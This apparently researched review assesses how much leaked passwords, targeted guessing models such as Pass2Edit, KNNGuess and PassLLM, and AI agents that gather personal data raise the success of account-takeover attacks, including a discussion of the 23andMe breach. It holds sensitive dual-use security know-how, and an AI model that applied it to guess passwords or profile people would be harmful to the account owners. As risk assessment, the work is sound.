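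Every study counted matches with stored passwords, not accounts taken over, so the rates overstate what an attacker would achieve at a well-protected login page. On other sites, an attacker may get more than 100 guesses. The RFGuess paper cites a finding that 72% of 182 leading websites allowed frequent failed logins without locking or slowing them. This is hard to reconcile with *Pass2Edit*, which cites a figure of 65% for sites that do have such limits. On a site with no limit, the rate for 1,000 guesses would be more relevant.

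## How often a leaked password opens another account

One of a person's old passwords helps an attacker much more than a name and a birthday alone. In tests on leaked data, software given a password from another of the person's accounts finds about 47% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses, mostly by trying the known password unchanged. However, when Google checked leaked passwords against its own live accounts, only about 7% still worked. Neither figure involves an agent, so any estimate of how much agents raise success has to start from them.

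### How many people reuse a password

*The Tangled Web of Password Reuse* (Das, Bonneau and colleagues, 2014) gives an early estimate of password reuse that later papers still cite. The researchers matched email addresses across ten leaks and found 6,077 people with passwords from at least two sites. The passwords were identical for 43% of these people, and for another 19%, one password contained the whole of the other. The remaining 38% had passwords that were unrelated or more heavily altered. The researchers also asked 224 people at several universities how they would choose a password for a new email account. Of those asked, 51% said they would reuse an existing password, 26% would modify one, and 21% would create a new one.

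Later estimates vary widely. *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service*, which covered 28.8 million users of 107 services, found that 38% had reused a password exactly and 20% had modified one. *The Next Domino To Fall*, a later version of that study by Wang, Jan and colleagues, found that 52% had done at least one of these, which is less than the sum of the two earlier figures, perhaps because some people did both. Li and Wang cite 21% to 33% for slight modification, in addition to the 20% to 59% for exact reuse mentioned earlier. Xiu and Wang (2024), in *PointerGuess*, cite 58% to 79% for the two combined, and Wang and Reiter (2018), in *How to End Password Reuse on the Web*, cite 75% to 93% for using the same or similar passwords on different sites.

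Some of this spread comes from counting people in some studies and pairs of accounts in others. Das and colleagues cite a study that followed half a million people for three months and found that the average user had 6.5 passwords, each used on 3.9 sites. That makes about 25 accounts. If the passwords are spread evenly, someone who knows the password to one account can open 2.9 of the other 24, so the chance for any particular account is

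(3.9 − 1) / (25 − 1) ≈ 12%.

Everyone in this example reuses passwords, but a leaked password fails on seven out of eight accounts. A survey asking whether people ever reuse passwords would measure a reuse rate of 100%, while a comparison of two leaks would measure 12%. The second rate is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a particular account.

How often people reuse a password also depends on the sites. *Pass2Edit* describes tests in which 27% to 64% of Chinese users had the same password on both sites, compared with 5% to 20% of English-speaking users. The type of site probably explains more of this gap than language does. Every pair of English-language sites in those tests included 000Webhost, which has more technical users. When Li and Wang later compared LinkedIn with MathWay, an education site, they found identical passwords for 32% of users, about the same as for most of the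 Chinese pairs. Password rules also contribute to the gap, because a site that requires eight characters forces anyone with a six-character favorite to change it.

How a collection was compiled can have an even larger effect. The 5% figure comes from 4iQ, a compilation of 1.4 billion leaked logins from many countries. In COMB, a similar compilation of 3.3 billion, 34% of pairs were identical. One possible reason is that people who assemble such files delete repeated entries, which also deletes evidence of reuse. Two test sets that researchers combined from Chinese leaks differed almost as much, at 64% and 31%.

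A larger sample suggests that the 43% found by Das and colleagues is too high for a typical pair of sites. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied 22 million email addresses that appeared in more than one of seven large leaks. Only 17% of the owners had reused a password. For most pairs of sites the rate was between 12% and 19%, close to the 12% in the example above, although it reached 38% for one pair. Of the people in three or more leaks, 7.1% had reused a password at least twice. Thomas and colleagues conclude that reuse is less common than the earlier study suggested, but their leaks were also newer and came mostly from different sites, so the comparison doesn't show whether people's habits improved.

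### Leaked passwords that still worked at Google

Comparing two old leaks can show that a person's passwords once matched, but only the site can check whether a leaked password works now. Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, ran that check on Google accounts. Between March 2016 and March 2017 they collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from leaks traded on underground forums or posted publicly. They also gathered passwords stolen by phishing kits, ready-made packages for running fake login pages, and by keyloggers, which record what people type. They then tested the passwords on Google accounts belonging to the same people, and Google forced a reset wherever one worked.

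| How the password was exposed | Google users checked | Password still worked | Odds of hijacking, compared with a random Google user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from another site | 751 million | 6.9% | 11.6 times |
| Keylogger | 1,616 | 11.9% | 38.5 times |
| Phishing kit | 2.3 million | 24.8% | 463.4 times |

The 6.9% for leaks measures long-term reuse, and Thomas and colleagues think it is probably too low. Many of the leaks dated from 2012 to 2014, so people had years to change their passwords, and Google had already reset some accounts after earlier leaks. Where a leak gave only a username, the researchers assumed the Google account with the same name belonged to the same person, which must sometimes have been wrong. The total also includes hashed passwords they could not recover. Excluding those raises the rate to 7.5%, but the remaining sample has too many weak passwords.

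Even with these corrections, the rate could be well below what an attacker would find at a less important site. People may take more care with their main email account, which they can use to reset most of their other passwords, than with a forum login. The result is therefore better evidence about valuable accounts than about accounts in general.

The rates for phishing and keyloggers do not measure reuse, because some victims were typing their Google password when it was stolen. Three-quarters of phished passwords failed, partly because many of the fake pages imitated other services that use an email address as the username, and partly because some visitors enter false details on purpose. About 5% of the Gmail addresses that people gave to phishing pages did not exist.

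The last column of the table is relevant to d, the chance that the right password is enough to get in. It covers only accounts whose exposed password was valid, yet the odds of hijacking were still 40 times higher after phishing than after a leak. Google asks for more evidence when a login comes from an unusual place or device. Of the phishing kits, 83% recorded the victim's location and 18% a phone number, which would help an attacker pass such checks. Leaks rarely contain these details. Phishers may also have used stolen passwords sooner, so the login checks may not account for the whole difference.

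The study also suggests that criminals were not routinely guessing altered versions of leaked passwords at the time. Among accounts where the leaked password did not work, the odds of ten or more failed logins in one week were only 1.4 times those for a random user. If attackers had routinely tried dozens of variations after a password failed, the ratio would probably have been much higher. An attacker who made fewer than ten guesses a week would not appear in this count.

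### Guessing the altered password

In credential tweaking, an attacker guesses altered versions of a leaked password. The first program for this, by Das and colleagues, applied common edits to the leaked password in a fixed order. Within 100 guesses it found 30% of the passwords that differed from the leaked one, compared with 14% for a standard cracking tool that did not use the leaked password. Nearly all of its success came from simple changes. It found 85% of the passwords that contained the leaked one or were contained in it, but only 4% of the rest.

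Later programs use millions of real password pairs to learn which changes are likely for a given password. Like the models that start from personal data, they build a password in steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, but each step also depends on the old password.

The programs differ mainly in what counts as a step. In Pass2Path, a neural network that Pal, Daniel and colleagues presented in *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (2019), each step is an edit, such as deleting a character. They trained it on 4iQ's 1.4 billion logins, and it guessed about 16% of passwords within 1,000 tries. Pass2Edit (2023) also predicts edits, but after each one it uses the partly changed password as well as the original. In PointerGuess (2024), each step produces one character of the new password, either copied from the old password or newly generated. KNNGuess, the 2026 model by Li and Wang, also writes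 one character at a time. It compares each case with stored examples of how other people changed their passwords, which helps when someone has kept a pattern but replaced the main word.

The table gives success rates within 100 guesses, excluding users who reused the old password unchanged. The first two columns of figures come from the papers that introduced Pass2Edit and PointerGuess. The last two come from Li and Wang, who ran all five models on the same test sets. TarGuess-II is the version of Wang and colleagues' 2016 framework that starts from a sister password.

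| Model | Ordinary users, original paper | Security-savvy users, original paper | Ordinary users, Li and Wang's test | Security-savvy users, Li and Wang's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarGuess-II (2016) | – | – | 20.92% | 7.06% |
| Pass2Path (2019) | – | – | 15.28% | 6.04% |
| Pass2Edit (2023) | 24.18% | 11.68% | 23.46% | 9.67% |
| PointerGuess (2024) | 25.21% | 12.34% | 22.12% | 8.58% |
| KNNGuess (2026) | – | – | 25.40% | 10.26% |

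KNNGuess has the lowest headline figure of the three newest models against security-savvy users, but it performs best when all three are run on the same test sets. Part of the discrepancy comes from how the papers sort their tests. The Pass2Edit paper counted an attack that used 000Webhost passwords to guess LinkedIn passwords as a test on security-savvy users, while Li and Wang counted it under ordinary users. This attack is easier than attacks on 000Webhost itself. Within 1,000 guesses, Pass2Edit found 21% of the differing passwords on LinkedIn but only 11% to 12% on 000Webhost. Moving the LinkedIn test to the ordinary group therefore lowers a model's average for security-savvy users, even though the model hasn't changed.

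The comparison isn't entirely fair, even though the models share a test set. Li and Wang kept the settings that the other models' authors had recommended, but chose their own model's settings by trying several on one of the test attacks. Success varied by up to 1.4 percentage points within 1,000 guesses across those settings. KNNGuess leads Pass2Edit against ordinary users by only 1.9 points within 100 guesses, so the true lead may be smaller.

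Progress since 2016 has been slow on either reading. Against ordinary users, TarGuess-II, a statistical model with no neural network, is within five points of the best 2026 model. Most of Pass2Path's rivals were designed to try common passwords, which it was not, so some of their gains over it have little to do with the sister password. Pass2Edit reports that adding a list of common passwords to Pass2Path raised its success on one Chinese site from 17% to 28% within 1,000 guesses. The same kind of list reduced its success against 000Webhost, where few people choose popular passwords.

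Adding back the people who reused their password unchanged works as in the earlier example with a 55% total. If r is their share and g the model's success rate on everyone else, the total is

r + (1 − r) × g.

In Li and Wang's tests on ordinary users, r averages about 29% and g is 25.4%. These give a total of about 47%, which agrees with the 47.10% they report when they include unchanged reuse. Roughly three-fifths of the successes therefore come from unchanged reuse and require no guessing model. For security-savvy users, r is about 18% and the total is 26.61%, so unchanged reuse accounts for an even larger share. Including unchanged reuse also shrinks the advantage of a better model. KNNGuess beats Pass2Edit and PointerGuess by an average of 11% in relative terms against ordinary users who changed their password, but by only 4% against all ordinary users.

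Most of the remaining successes come early. Against all ordinary users, KNNGuess finds 43% of passwords within ten guesses, 47% within 100 and 51% within 1,000. The pattern is weaker for security-savvy people who altered their password, where the rate rises from 6% within ten guesses to 16% within 1,000.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has several of the target's old passwords. Xiu and Wang built a version of PointerGuess that uses them, and its success rate was 31% higher, in relative terms, than the original's. Some of that gain is ordinary credential stuffing, since each additional old password is another chance of an exact match.

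*MDIGuess* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) combines old passwords, personal data and common passwords in one neural model. Across eight test attacks, the model guessed an average of 35.14% of passwords within 1,000 tries, a relative improvement of 44% over four earlier models. Names, birthdays and usernames helped in a test where they were available. TarGuess had already combined personal data with a user's passwords from other sites.

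The 35.14% figure can't be ranked against KNNGuess's results. With the same guess budget, KNNGuess found 31% of ordinary users' passwords when passwords reused unchanged were excluded and 51% when they were included, so 35.14% could look strong or weak depending on which users are counted. The mix of sites would matter just as much. The relative improvement is more informative because it comes from models tested side by side.

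### The 23andMe breach

*23andMe fined for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a credential stuffing attack on the genetic testing company. Between April and September 2023, a hacker tried logins stolen in unrelated breaches, which work when people reuse a password unchanged on another site. The regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million for inadequate security.

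23andMe counted about 14,000 accounts opened by attackers, or roughly 0.1% of its 14 million customers, according to *The 23andMe Data Breach* (Holthouse, Owens and Bhunia, 2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin puts the number higher, at around 14,601, in *ICO fines 23andMe £2.3 million* (2025), and DLA Piper's *Compliance recommendations from Privacy Commissioners' report on 23andMe data breach* (2025) puts it at more than 18,000.

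The 0.1% is the number of opened accounts divided by all customers, including those for whom the attacker had no leaked password, so it is not a success rate. In the terms used earlier, it is closer to a × g × d than to g. If leaked passwords had worked as often as they did at Google, 6.9% of the time, 14,000 successes would mean that the attacker had tried about 200,000 customers, or 1.4% of the total. The attacker could have tried many more customers, with a much lower success rate.

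The opened accounts exposed far more people than their owners because 23andMe lets customers see information about their genetic relatives. The attacker used the accounts to reach about 5.5 million profiles in the relative-finding feature and 1.4 million in family trees, or nearly 500 profiles for each account. The data included names, birth years, locations and ancestry, and the attacker offered it for sale at $1 to $10 a person.

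Better password guessing might have opened more accounts, but it would have had less effect on the number of people exposed. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada counts 7 million affected customers, about half of the customer base, and many of the profiles visible from additional accounts would already have been exposed. An agent could have made more difference by choosing which accounts to open or by sorting the stolen data, and neither task depends on finding passwords.

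Holthouse and colleagues cite an analysis by Akto, a security company, that found no limit on login attempts at 23andMe. This made it easier to test stolen logins in bulk. But limiting guesses on each account would have done little, because credential stuffing usually needs only one guess per account. In response, 23andMe reset every customer's password and required a second login step.

### How much success needs no agent

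Given a user's leaked password from another site, conventional software guesses the password within 100 tries for about 47% of ordinary users and 27% of security-savvy users. These rates come from laboratory tests on old leaks and are probably too high for a well-defended account today. The Google study gives a more realistic rate of about 7% for an important account, but it tested only the exact leaked password. No comparable study has tried altered passwords on live accounts, so the success rate for an attacker who tries both the exact password and altered versions is unknown.

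Estimates of password reuse roughly indicate how much guessing could improve. If 58% to 79% of people reuse or slightly modify their passwords, as Xiu and Wang report, a program that found every such password would beat the present 47% by 11 to 32 points. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because the range and the 47% come from different groups of people. A large language model could improve on the 47% by guessing more of these passwords, or those of people who make more drastic changes. It could not improve on the 29% who change nothing, because the leaked password already opens their other accounts.

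An agent would also save little labor at this stage, because an attacker who has the person's password for another account only has to run a guessing program. In Li and Wang's speed test, the slowest of five neural models, KNNGuess, produced about 900 guesses a second on a workstation with one graphics card. At that rate, a list of 100 guesses for one person takes about a tenth of a second.

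## Do language models guess passwords better than older tools?

Language models trained on leaked passwords can guess passwords better than older programs, probably by a few percentage points. Small general models without that training did far worse than simple handwritten rules. Neither result shows what a frontier model (one of the most capable general models available) could do, and no public study has tested a 2026 frontier model at guessing real people's passwords.

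### Models trained on leaked passwords

A language model predicts each piece of text from the preceding text. A Markov model builds a password in much the same way but uses only the previous few characters, so researchers had good reason to try language models. In *PassGPT*, Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) trained a model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only on leaked passwords. The model guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as programs based on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates passwords and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

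PassGPT was small, with about 85 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was not trained on ordinary text and used no information about its targets.

In August 2025, Zou and colleagues presented PassLLM, which takes a general model already trained on ordinary text and trains it further on leaked passwords. For targeted guessing, they also gave the model information about each person. Carlini and colleagues had suggested three months earlier that attackers could train a model this way. The method works with several families of models that anyone can download, so companies that sell access to larger models couldn't prevent it by refusing requests.

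Zou and colleagues tested PassLLM on passwords from 11 leaks. The table shows its relative lead over the best competing method, grouped by what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knows | PassLLM's relative lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (trawling) | 2.87% to 17.07% |
| Personal data | 15.10% to 45.98% |
| A sister password | 6.31% to 13.87% |
| Personal data and a sister password | 13.44% to 36.14% |

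Language models' lead over older programs was largest with personal data alone. General models may do better there because they have already learned how people write names and dates, or the older programs may have left more room for improvement. With a sister password, many successes come from small edits that older programs already find.

These percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. If s is PassLLM's success rate and r is its relative lead, its rival's success rate is s / (1 + r), so

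gain in percentage points = s − s / (1 + r).

With personal data, PassLLM found 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses. If its relative lead over the rival was 15.10% on the leak where it found 31.63%, the rival would have found about 27.5% (31.63 / 1.151), a difference of 4.1 percentage points.

That pairing is only a guess, because the ends of the two ranges may come from different datasets. There are four ways to pair them:

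| PassLLM's success rate | Relative lead | Rival's success rate | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.54% | 15.10% | 10.9% | 1.6 |
| 12.54% | 45.98% | 8.6% | 3.9 |
| 31.63% | 15.10% | 27.5% | 4.1 |
| 31.63% | 45.98% | 21.7% | 10.0 |

PassLLM could have gained ten points only if it had its highest success rate and its largest relative lead on the same leak. That is possible, but a large relative lead is easier to achieve over a rival that finds few passwords. If the largest lead came with the lowest success rate, and the smallest lead with the highest success rate, the gain was about four points in both cases.

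Takeovers would rise in proportion, so an attacker who switched from the best older program to PassLLM could expect 15% to 46% more takeovers with the same targets and personal data.

The gain is smaller when the attacker already has a sister password. Pass2Edit, one of the strongest older programs, guessed 24.18% of ordinary users' altered passwords in its own paper's tests. Against a rival with that success rate, a relative lead of 6.31% to 13.87% would be 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. KNNGuess, a specialist program without a large language model, beats its two best rivals by a relative 8.52% to 27.66% (18.09% on average) across ordinary and security-savvy users. Li and Wang compared it with five older programs but not with PassLLM, so it is unclear whether a large language model is the best guesser for this attack. Researchers at Nankai University developed both KNNGuess and PassLLM, so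 an independent comparison would be more convincing than either set of results.

### General models asked to guess

In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested three small open language models that had no special training on passwords. They generated 20,000 synthetic profiles, each with a password and details such as a name, username, birthdate, hobbies and email address. They then gave the models each profile's details and asked for ten likely passwords.

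The best model, TinyLlama, found 1.34% of the passwords within ten guesses. Falcon-RW-1B found 0.64% and Flan-T5-Small 0.57%. These scores counted a guess as correct even if its capital letters or punctuation were wrong. When Rehman and colleagues required an exact match, none of the models found any passwords.

Older methods did much better than language models, but inconsistencies in the paper make the exact size of the gap unreliable. Its results table lists five older methods, with success rates from 17.0% to 31.1% within ten guesses. The table puts handwritten rules at 21.9%, but the text gives 33.07%. In its conclusion, the paper names Flan-T5-Small as the best language model, although TinyLlama scored higher. The gap is large on any of these figures, since even the weakest older method found more than twelve times as many passwords as TinyLlama.

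The synthetic passwords are a more serious problem, because Rehman and colleagues don't explain how they made them. If a program built the passwords by joining pieces of each profile, handwritten rules that join the same pieces would easily guess them. The results make this plausible. According to the paper's text, handwritten rules found 33% of the passwords within ten guesses. RFGuess, which was trained on tens of thousands of real passwords from each site it attacked, found 4% to 21% within ten guesses and needed 1,000 to reach 33% on its best site. Simple rules are unlikely to be that much better than a trained program, so the synthetic passwords were probably much easier for rules to guess than real ones.

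The language models may also have made fewer than ten usable guesses. Flan-T5-Small scored 0.57% whether it was allowed one guess, five or ten, so its later guesses added nothing. The researchers limited the length of each answer, which could have cut some lists short. Part of the failure may therefore come from trouble producing lists rather than from poor password guessing.

### Why the results differ

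PassLLM's lowest success rate with personal data is more than nine times TinyLlama's. The two experiments differed in guess budget, model size, model training and target passwords.

PassLLM had 100 guesses and the small models had ten, but this explains little of the gap in their success rates. On the six leaks in the RFGuess tests, going from ten guesses to 100 multiplied the success rate by 1.3 to 2.1. A similar gain would take TinyLlama from 1.34% to less than 3%, still far below PassLLM's 12.54%.

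Model size doesn't seem decisive either. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) used a trawling version of PassLLM with half a billion parameters, fewer than TinyLlama's 1.1 billion. A small model can evidently learn to guess passwords, although one without special training may have trouble even following the request.

The effect of the synthetic passwords is harder to judge. If they were simple combinations of personal facts, they should have been easy for any model that tried such combinations. But if the program that generated them didn't follow the patterns real people use, a model that had learned those patterns could make realistic guesses that were counted as wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that guessed poorly would also do poorly on passwords chosen by people.

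Training on leaked passwords is the most likely main cause. Ordinary text contains many names and dates, but it gives little indication of how often people put a birth year after a first name in passwords, or which nickname they prefer. With only 10 or 100 guesses, an attacker needs to know which of many plausible passwords are the most common. Leaked passwords provide those frequencies directly, and the older programs also depend on them.

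Zou and colleagues argue that general models such as GPT-4o are limited at specialized tasks like password guessing because their training data lacks the relevant material. Rehman and colleagues similarly attribute their models' failure largely to a lack of training on leaked passwords, and suggest such training as the next step. The cleanest test of this explanation would be to have the same model guess the same real passwords before and after that training.

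In this comparison, how well the language models guessed passwords depended on whether they had been trained on leaked data. An attacker who simply asked one of these small models for guesses would have done better with a list of rules. Training a model on leaks would have produced a better guesser than the older programs, but the attacker would also have needed the leaked data and the skill to use it.

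### What knowledge of ordinary text adds

PassLLM combines a general model's knowledge of ordinary text with training on passwords. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, tried to find out how much the general knowledge contributes. They took the public version of GPT-2, already trained on web text, and trained it further on passwords from RockYou, a leak that reflects habits from 2009. They compared it with PassGPT, which was trained only on passwords, and with Hashcat, a standard cracking tool that applies handwritten rules to a word list. None of the programs had any personal data.

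| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | – | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Anand and colleagues report a 16% gain over PassGPT. Both success rates come from the same test, so this converts exactly to a rise of 3.16 percentage points, from 19.37% to 22.53%. Relative gains can also change when one paper cites another. Anand and colleagues say PassGPT guessed about 20% more unseen passwords than the earlier adversarial network, whereas *PassGPT* reports twice as many as that network.

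General knowledge from ordinary text may have produced the improvement, but PassGPT+ also has 12 layers instead of PassGPT's eight and went through its training passwords three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these changes separately, so a larger model with more training might have improved by as much without the general knowledge.

The percentages in the table can't be compared with the success rates for targeted guessing. Anand and colleagues counted each distinct password once, however many people used it, and removed every test password that also appeared in the training data. This excludes most of the popular passwords, which a trawling attacker tries first. A rate of 0.01% within 10,000 guesses therefore doesn't mean an attacker would get into only one account in 10,000.

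The table is also weak evidence about small numbers of guesses. At 10,000 guesses, Hashcat cracked about five more passwords than PassGPT+ out of 2.4 million, and each program was run only once. PassGPT+ also drew its guesses at random according to their probability instead of listing the most probable ones first, so its first 10,000 guesses were not its best. The experiment neither shows nor rules out an advantage for language models at an online login page, where the order of guesses matters most.

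At larger budgets, PassGPT+ overtook Hashcat's handwritten rules, finding 5.66% of the passwords within ten million guesses compared with 4.65%. PassGPT+ is therefore more relevant to offline guessing, where the speed of large models becomes a problem. A trawling attacker can try one list on every account, but a targeted attacker needs a new list for each person. Hardware that computes billions of hashes a second could check 100 million guesses in less than a second, but generating them for one person would take about 31 hours at the 900 guesses a second that KNNGuess produced in Li and Wang's test.

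Zou and colleagues sped up guessing by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which made the trawling version of PassLLM 11.5 times faster without much loss of accuracy. Their example of efficient generation is still only 1,000 guesses per user, which is enough for most login pages but far fewer than the hundred trillion guesses expected in a serious offline attack.

Anand and colleagues also tested PassGPT+ on a 2020 leak, after removing every password that appeared in RockYou. It guessed 17.72% of the remaining passwords within 100 million guesses, 79% of its rate on the RockYou test. This suggests that people's habits had not changed enough by 2020 to make old training data useless, although leaks can contain passwords much older than the leak itself. The test covered only passwords of up to ten characters, and longer ones could be harder to guess.

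### Frontier models

The models in *When Intelligence Fails* are a poor guide to frontier models, which are far larger and much better at following instructions. A frontier model would probably produce ten sensible guesses for every profile, which the small models may not have done. But the study provides almost no evidence on whether those guesses would match real passwords more often than a specialist program's guesses.

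Some password studies have used larger general models for tasks other than guessing. Mazin and colleagues used them to reword the instruction given to the small trained model that did the guessing. The share of test passwords the small model found within 20,000 guesses rose from 2.02% to as much as 8.48%. When a much smaller general model, run locally, did the rewording, the share reached 8.28%. The researchers chose the best wording by its score on the test passwords, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. A trained model's results can depend heavily on how its instruction is worded, but the study provides no evidence that a more capable general model adds much.

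In *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure*, Atzori, Caruccio and colleagues (2025) had six general models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, create passwords from 100 volunteers' personal data and judge whether passwords were weak or strong. Claude 2.1 was the most accurate at judging strength, with 75% of its answers correct. Adding information from social media raised this to 77%.

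These scores are weak evidence of how well language models guess passwords. The weak passwords came from a program that combines personal facts, and the strong ones came from a language model, so the models were distinguishing between two kinds of machine-made password. Recognizing a birthday in a password is also much easier than working out which password someone chose. Atzori and colleagues warn that attackers could use language models to guess passwords from public information, but they didn't test this on the volunteers' real passwords.

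An older targeted guessing program found only 22 of 25,000 strong passwords that language models had created, or fewer than one in 1,000. The program had learned how people change their passwords, so this result doesn't show that machine-made passwords are safe from an attacker who knows how models generate them.

Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* (2026) gives a reason for concern. The security company Irregular asked frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to create passwords. One had 16 characters, with a mix of uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols, and looked strong. But Irregular describes passwords made this way as "predictable by design". A password's strength depends on how many alternatives an attacker would have to try, which security researchers measure in bits:

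number of guesses ≈ 2<sup>bits</sup>.

A password with 20 bits of entropy would take about a million guesses, and one with 100 bits would take a 31-digit number of guesses. If a model favors certain patterns, a password it generates can look complicated but have far fewer bits than its length suggests. This evidence is the closest thing to a public password test of 2026 frontier models, but it concerns passwords that models invent, not how well they guess the ones people choose.

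Frontier models may guess well when people make large changes to an old password. In one of Li and Wang's examples, a person used "Shark0301" on one site and "Bear03" on another. The words share few letters, so a program that has learned only small edits would probably miss the connection, but a general model has learned that sharks and bears are both animals.

That knowledge still leaves many candidates. If there are 50 familiar animals and four plausible endings for each, there are 200 candidates, twice the usual limit for online guessing, and the person may not have chosen an animal. To do well, the model would also need to know which replacements people prefer, and leaked passwords are a better source for that than ordinary text. KNNGuess already uses leaked passwords to guess some of these changes without a general model's knowledge.

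A convincing test would need to compare a frontier model with PassLLM and the best specialist programs on the same people, with the same information and 100 guesses each. Using old public leaks could make the frontier model look better than it is, because RockYou and similar lists are freely available online and its training data might include the test passwords. Passwords from consenting volunteers would avoid this problem, though people who volunteer for a password study may not be typical.

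A frontier model that guesses passwords poorly could still be dangerous as part of an agent, because the agent could run a specialist guessing program. The agent's success rate on each account would then be the same as the program's, and a person running the program with the same data would do equally well. Any uplift would have to come from the rest of the work, such as finding the personal data that the program needs.

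## Can agents collect the personal data an attacker needs?

Agents can find the contact details and career history of someone with a large public presence within minutes, for a few cents to a few dollars. It is much less clear whether they can find the birthdays and usernames that help a program guess passwords. The main studies did not compare what their agents collected with the targets' real passwords, so they are evidence of what the research costs and how many people an attacker could research, but not of how many passwords it would reveal.

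### Contact details of professors

In *When LLMs Go Online* (USENIX Security 2025), Kim, Song and colleagues at KAIST asked models from 2024 for five kinds of data about computer science professors: names, email addresses, phone numbers, office addresses and personal web pages. They gave each model only the name of a university and had it list the professors, then look up each one. They repeated this for ten leading universities.

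Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training. In the second, it could search Google but saw only the short excerpts on the results page. In the third, it could also open pages and follow links. The table shows the results for the third condition.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
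| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

These agents collected an average of 497 and 536 correct items across the five kinds of data, while the same two models collected only 175 and 348 without web access. Claude without web access named more real professors than either agent, but only 795 of the 1,384 people it listed were real professors. The researchers also looked for students in the labs of 50 of the professors, and web access made even more difference there. Only the agents that could open pages produced usable lists of students' names, and they found much less contact information for students than for professors.

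The paper describes the 95.9% as precision, but the researchers asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if any of the answers was right. An attacker who got conflicting answers would have no answer key to show which was correct. If the attempts were independent, an agent that was right only 47% of the time would score 95.9%, because 1 − 0.528<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.959. Repeated attempts probably resemble one another, so the rate for a single attempt is likely to be well above 47%.

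Collecting one person's data took 9.1 seconds and cost 2.2 cents on average, but Kim and colleagues measured this on the agent that saw only search excerpts, which was worse at finding office addresses and phone numbers. An agent that reads whole pages costs more because it processes more text. Kim and colleagues also found that the models' safeguards against such requests worked only some of the time.

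Professors are unusually easy targets because universities publish their details. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues had models write emails to 60 people, given only each person's email address, and asked the recipients whether the personal details were right. Depending on the type of email, up to 12.1% of academic researchers said none of the details were accurate. Among professionals outside universities, up to 40.7% said so, even when the model could search the web.

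### Fuller profiles

Newer agents collect far more than contact details. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that starts with a person's name and affiliation and uses what it finds to plan further searches. They tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person, and 93% were correct. Human experts found 15 per person, all correct. The agent cost less than $3 per person but took 21 minutes, slightly longer than the experts' 18. A version with GPT-4o took five minutes and found 70 facts, though it refused to research 30% of the people.

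Web access accounted for most of the success here, too. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o about the same people, 71% of the facts it gave with a search tool were correct, compared with none of those it gave without one.

The researchers then repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, collected 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This is the best evidence that agents can profile people outside universities, but the test didn't measure how many useful facts the agent missed.

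Profiles can be much cheaper if the agent doesn't have to search for sources. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) used language models to read the LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals. Each profile took eight and a half minutes and cost about 16 cents in model fees. In total, the system extracted 711 correct items, with 15 errors and 25 omissions. The 16 cents doesn't include the cost of maintaining logged-in accounts on both sites, which try to detect and ban automated visitors. The participants came from a professional network, so they may have had fuller LinkedIn pages than most people.

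### Are these the facts people put in passwords?

Names, usernames and birthdays are the most useful facts for guessing passwords. Kim and colleagues collected five kinds of data, including names, which an attacker with a named target already has. Universities usually assign email addresses, often based on the person's name, and an office phone number is not the mobile number someone might use in a password. An agent could therefore score nearly 100% on this test and still give a password-guessing program almost no useful new information.

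The fuller profiles are more promising, but it is uncertain how much they would help an attacker. Casoria and Romano put dates of birth in the same category as names, profile photos, birthplaces and places of residence. The system found 44 correct items in that category and missed none. If those include a name and a photo for each of the 14 people, 16 items are left for dates of birth, birthplaces and places of residence. Many of the 16 were probably places of residence, which LinkedIn profiles usually show, so the system may have found few dates of birth.

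In the study by Chen and colleagues, most of the facts concerned people's achievements and online presence. Facts about achievements are unlikely to help an attacker, since Dürmuth and colleagues' guessing model gave no extra weight to schools and employers. Facts about online presence could help more because they can reveal usernames, and Chen and colleagues note that many people use the same or similar nicknames on several platforms.

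An agent might also learn the names of pets, partners and children from posts and photos. The leaks that researchers use to test guessing programs don't contain these names, so nobody knows how much they would improve guessing. Data stolen from a victim's browser would give an agent more information than public pages do.

Atzori and colleagues ran a tool called SODA ADVANCE on 100 volunteers in an experiment that combined public profiles with passwords. The tool starts with a person's name and photo, collects public data from Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram, and uses facial recognition to check that the accounts belong to the same person. It collects the data by conventional scraping, so this kind of profiling doesn't require language model agents.

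The experiment shows that software can rebuild a profile from public pages. But the researchers tested machine-made passwords, so they didn't learn whether the volunteers had used those facts in their own passwords.

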